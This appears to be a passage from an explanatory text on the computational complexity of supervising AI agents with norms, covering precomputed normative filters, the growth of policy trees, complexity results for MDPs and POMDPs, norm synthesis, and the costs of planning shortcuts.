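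A stakeholder with 20 private rules has over a million possible selections to submit. Checking whether a given selection supports the desired conclusion takes linear time, but Governatori and colleagues prove that finding one that does is NP-complete. This difficulty offers little protection against manipulation in small debates. In Alcaraz's taxi tests, each norm had at most three arguments for and against its application, so a company could try every combination. A designer can prevent this manipulation by requiring stakeholders to submit all their rules, but manufacturers then lose the confidentiality Alcaraz wanted to protect.

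### Running the prover in advance

A fast prover can still slow down training if it runs at every step. Neufeld measured this slowdown in 2024 with the merchant who must avoid danger and negotiate when attacked. To fix it, Neufeld computed all the verdicts beforehand and stored them in a table called a "normative filter".

The table works because the verdict on an action depends only on the labels that the norms mention. If two squares have the same relevant labels, the prover will reach the same conclusions about both. Neufeld's algorithm builds the table in three steps:

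1. List every label that occurs in the norms.
2. For every combination of these labels and every action, run the prover and count the violations.
3. Store the counts, so that the agent or its judge can look them up.

Building the table took 484 milliseconds. The last column below adds this to the training time:

| Training episodes | Prover at every step | Stored verdicts | Stored verdicts, including construction |
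|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 733 ms | 3 ms | 487 ms |
| 1,000 | 1,509 ms | 7 ms | 491 ms |
| 3,000 | 4,542 ms | 21 ms | 505 ms |

Neufeld reports that the table reduced training time by 99.54% on average, excluding the time needed to build it. With construction included, the saving is about 33% for 500 episodes and 89% for 3,000. The time saved exceeds the construction time after about 330 episodes. The times are short because the game is small, so they don't show how long the prover would take with a realistic norm base.

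The number of combinations doubles with each new label. The next table assumes an agent with eight actions and a prover that takes a tenth of a millisecond per run:

| Labels in the norms | Runs of the prover | Time to build the table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,192 | 0.8 seconds |
| 20 | 8.4 million | 14 minutes |
| 30 | 8.6 billion | 10 days |

Many of these combinations can never occur. For example, the merchant can't be at home and at the market at once. Neufeld suggests removing impossible combinations, which could make the table much smaller. If 20 of the labels were locations and the agent was always at exactly one of them, there would be 20 combinations of those labels instead of over a million.

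Storing the verdicts also makes the supervisor less flexible. If somebody adds a norm while the agent is running, as Waldner and colleagues did with their robot arm, the old table is out of date. The table contains only counts, so it doesn't show why an action violates a norm. To explain a violation, the supervisor would have to run the prover again for that state, which takes little computation if people only occasionally ask for an explanation.

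### How quickly plans multiply

Looking several steps ahead takes much more computation when the agent can't see the whole state, because a plan must specify what to do after each possible observation. Such a plan is a policy tree, which starts with one action and has a branch for each observation, leading to the next action.

With |A| actions and |Ω| observations, a tree of depth d contains N = 1 + |Ω| + |Ω|² + … + |Ω|^(d−1) actions, and there are |A|^N different trees. Even with only two actions and two observations, the number grows very quickly:

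| Depth | Actions in each tree | Possible trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 billion |
| 7 | 127 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Planners don't have to examine every tree, because they can discard those that are not best for any belief. This makes the room example, which has two states, easy to solve, but in larger problems too many trees may remain.

A supervisor that tracks only which states are possible, not how probable they are, has a similar problem. With n states, there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of possible states, so 10 states give up to 1,023 sets and 20 give up to about a million. For the 257-state maze that Carr and colleagues split into parts, the upper limit is about 2 × 10⁷⁷, though observations rule out most of these sets.

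### Planning problems from easy to impossible

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) established the basic results for MDPs and POMDPs. The table combines these results with others for planners that ignore probabilities. In the first three rows, size is the number of states. In the next four, the input is a compact description, such as a list of yes-or-no facts and the effects of each action.

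| Planning problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Best policy when the agent sees the state | P-complete |
| Best plan of limited length without any observations | NP-complete |
| Best plan of limited length with partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed sequence of actions that works in every case, with polynomial length | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Fixed sequence that works in every case, with any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
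| Comply for ever in every case when the agent sees the state | EXP-complete |
| Comply for ever in every case with partial observations | 2-EXP-complete |
| Reach a goal with more than a given probability, with partial observations and no time limit | Undecidable |

In the first group, planning without observations is easier than planning with partial ones. An agent that observes nothing needs only a list of actions, which for five steps contains 5 actions. If the agent can receive either of two observations after each action, it needs a tree, which for five steps contains 31. The agent without observations usually does worse because it can't adapt.

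Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that, for POMDPs, there is most likely no efficient way to follow the best policy, even after unlimited precomputation. A table of verdicts works for the merchant because there are only a few combinations of labels, but a table of the best actions for a POMDP would have to cover far too many histories. Even when the agent sees the state, highly parallel algorithms most likely can't solve the planning problem unless every action has a predictable result.

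The fixed sequences in the table are the conformant plans that Adam and Eiter use to avoid frogs. An agent with four possible moves at each step has 4,096 six-step plans, and a frog has the same number of six-step paths. With two frogs, there are nearly 17 million combinations of paths to check for each plan. Plants don't move, so the solver can skip this check when there are no frogs.

Planning is even harder for a team whose members each see only part of the situation, such as the harbour patrol of Gasparini and colleagues. Finding the best plan is provably intractable in the worst case, even if there are fewer steps than states.

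### Why probabilities can make the problem unsolvable

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether any policy gives its robot a more than 95% chance of delivering a package without a violation. If the robot can't see the whole state and has no time limit, no algorithm can answer every question of this kind. But a computer can always decide whether some policy is certain to comply forever, though this may take an enormous amount of time.

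Rintanen explains the difference in *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*. In a worst-case problem, the planner can examine each possible course of events separately and accept the plan if every one is acceptable. When the problem concerns an expected cost or a probability, the planner has to weigh all of them together, and without a time limit there may be infinitely many.

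Rintanen's method for complying forever is the deletion procedure that produces the set W. When the agent can't see the whole state, the method runs the same procedure on sets of possible states, treating each set as a single state. The procedure takes time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states can be exponential in the number of facts, and the number of sets can be exponential in the number of states.

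Worst-case planning can also limit accumulated penalties. Suppose a robot may collect at most five penalty points in any ten steps. The designer can add the last ten penalties to the state and forbid any action that would exceed the limit. If the penalty at each step can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, this multiplies the number of states by up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. Such a limit allows minor violations, which a strict ban would not, and still requires no probabilities.

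The criterion a supervisor can compute is therefore often the wrong one to use. In the room example, requiring that no violation be possible was too strict, and limiting expected cost was more sensible. But over an unlimited period, the planner may be unable to determine whether a policy keeps expected cost within the limit.

Discounting lets a planner approximate the total cost well by looking a limited number of steps ahead. If the cost of each step is at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after step 66 adds less than 0.01 to the total. With a factor of 0.99, the planner has to look 917 steps ahead for the same accuracy. But approximation may not settle whether any policy meets an exact limit. If the lowest possible cost is exactly 0.5 and the limit is "below 0.5", increasingly accurate estimates may never give a definite answer.

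### Designing norms automatically

The difficulty changes again in norm synthesis, where the designer specifies a goal for a group of agents and a computer looks for restrictions that guarantee the goal if every agent complies. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes static norms, which always forbid the same actions in the same state, from dynamic norms, which can also depend on what has happened before.

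In their example, a producer can serve only one customer at a time. Two customers keep requesting the same product, and the designer wants every request to succeed eventually. When both are waiting, a static norm can forbid serving the first customer, forbid serving the second, or forbid neither. The first two options leave one customer waiting forever, and the third allows the same outcome. A dynamic norm can make the producer alternate between them.

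Finding suitable static norms is NP-complete, and finding dynamic ones is EXP-complete, with size measured by the number of states and the length of the goal. Dynamic norms may need enough memory to distinguish exponentially many situations. But a designer can find the norms before the system starts, so the search doesn't delay the agent's decisions.

### What the shortcuts give up

A short lookahead horizon keeps the tree from growing too large, but the supervisor can miss a trap beyond the horizon. Rintanen describes a robot that climbs into a hole to collect a valuable object because its current plan ends there, although it can't get out to pursue its next goal. Adding an estimate of future violations to the last step can help if the estimate covers situations like the hole.

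Adam and Eiter also consider only the cells near the agent. The agent and a frog can each move one cell per step, so they can get two cells closer per step. A window with radius r therefore gives reliable information for only r/2 steps. To account for every frog that could interfere with a six-step plan, the window would need a radius of 12, but the Gardener tests used 3 and 5. Replanning after every step lets the agent react to frogs that enter the window later, though by then it may already be in a dead end.

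Planners such as POMCP also save time by working with a sample of possible states. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a patient is behind a door. A sample of 1,000 states will include none with a patient there 37% of the time, and the planner would need to sample about 4,600 states to reduce that figure to 1%. Sampling is therefore a poor way to check a norm that forbids even a small risk of serious harm. A separate shield that tracks every possible state can enforce such norms while the planner uses samples for everything else.

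Tracking only the set of possible states ignores how likely they are, and it can also make an agent fail at recurring duties. Rintanen gives an example with three states, a, b and c, in which an agent that observes nothing must visit b again and again. One action swaps a and b, and the other swaps b and c. If the agent alternates between them, it keeps returning to b wherever it started. But all three states remain possible after every action, so a policy based only on the set of possible states will choose the same action every time and may never reach b. The supervisor has to remember more than the set to handle such duties.

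Another shortcut is to consider only policies with a short description, such as "enter after two quiet readings in a row and leave at the first noise". In the room example, this policy is worth about 0.3 less than the best one. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best small policy for a limited number of steps is easier than finding the best policy of any size, but still at least as hard as any problem in NP.

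Calculating exactly how well a given small policy will do is also hard. The problem is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE that concerns whether more than half of a huge number of possible outcomes are favourable. This affects even a supervisor that only audits plans proposed by others. In practice, the supervisor can estimate the risk by simulating the plan many times. If the true chance of a violation is 1.2%, 10,000 simulations will usually give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points. That is accurate enough for the room, but not for a norm that limits the risk to one in a million.

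### What a faster computer can't fix

In the room example, leaving immediately is worth 0 and the best policy is worth about 3.2, so better planning can add at most about 3.2. If the robot knew whether each room was occupied, it would enter only the 70% that are empty and gain 10 each time, for an average of 7 across all rooms. The remaining gain of about 3.8 is out of reach because the microphone is imperfect, and only better information can recover it.

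Huang and colleagues give an example where an agent can never learn what it needs to know, however much it computes. A new customer joins a system with a single producer and wants to find out whether the producer serves customers in a fixed rotation or in the order of their requests. The newcomer sees only which customers are waiting for the producer. If every customer requests the product again as soon as possible, both methods serve them in the same order forever, so the newcomer can't tell which method the producer uses.

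If the newcomer is allowed to cancel its request and make a new one, it can tell the rotation from a queue by doing so at least twice and watching who gets served in between. It keeps its turn under the rotation but goes to the back of a queue. The designer can also change the rotation so that the two methods produce different observations whatever the newcomer does.

A computer can check whether an agent new to a system will be able to identify the system's norms. Huang and colleagues show that deciding whether the agent will succeed however it behaves takes polynomial time, while deciding whether it can succeed by choosing its actions well is PSPACE-complete. A designer who can run only the first check may therefore have to build a system that reveals its norms to every newcomer, including those that make no effort to discover them.
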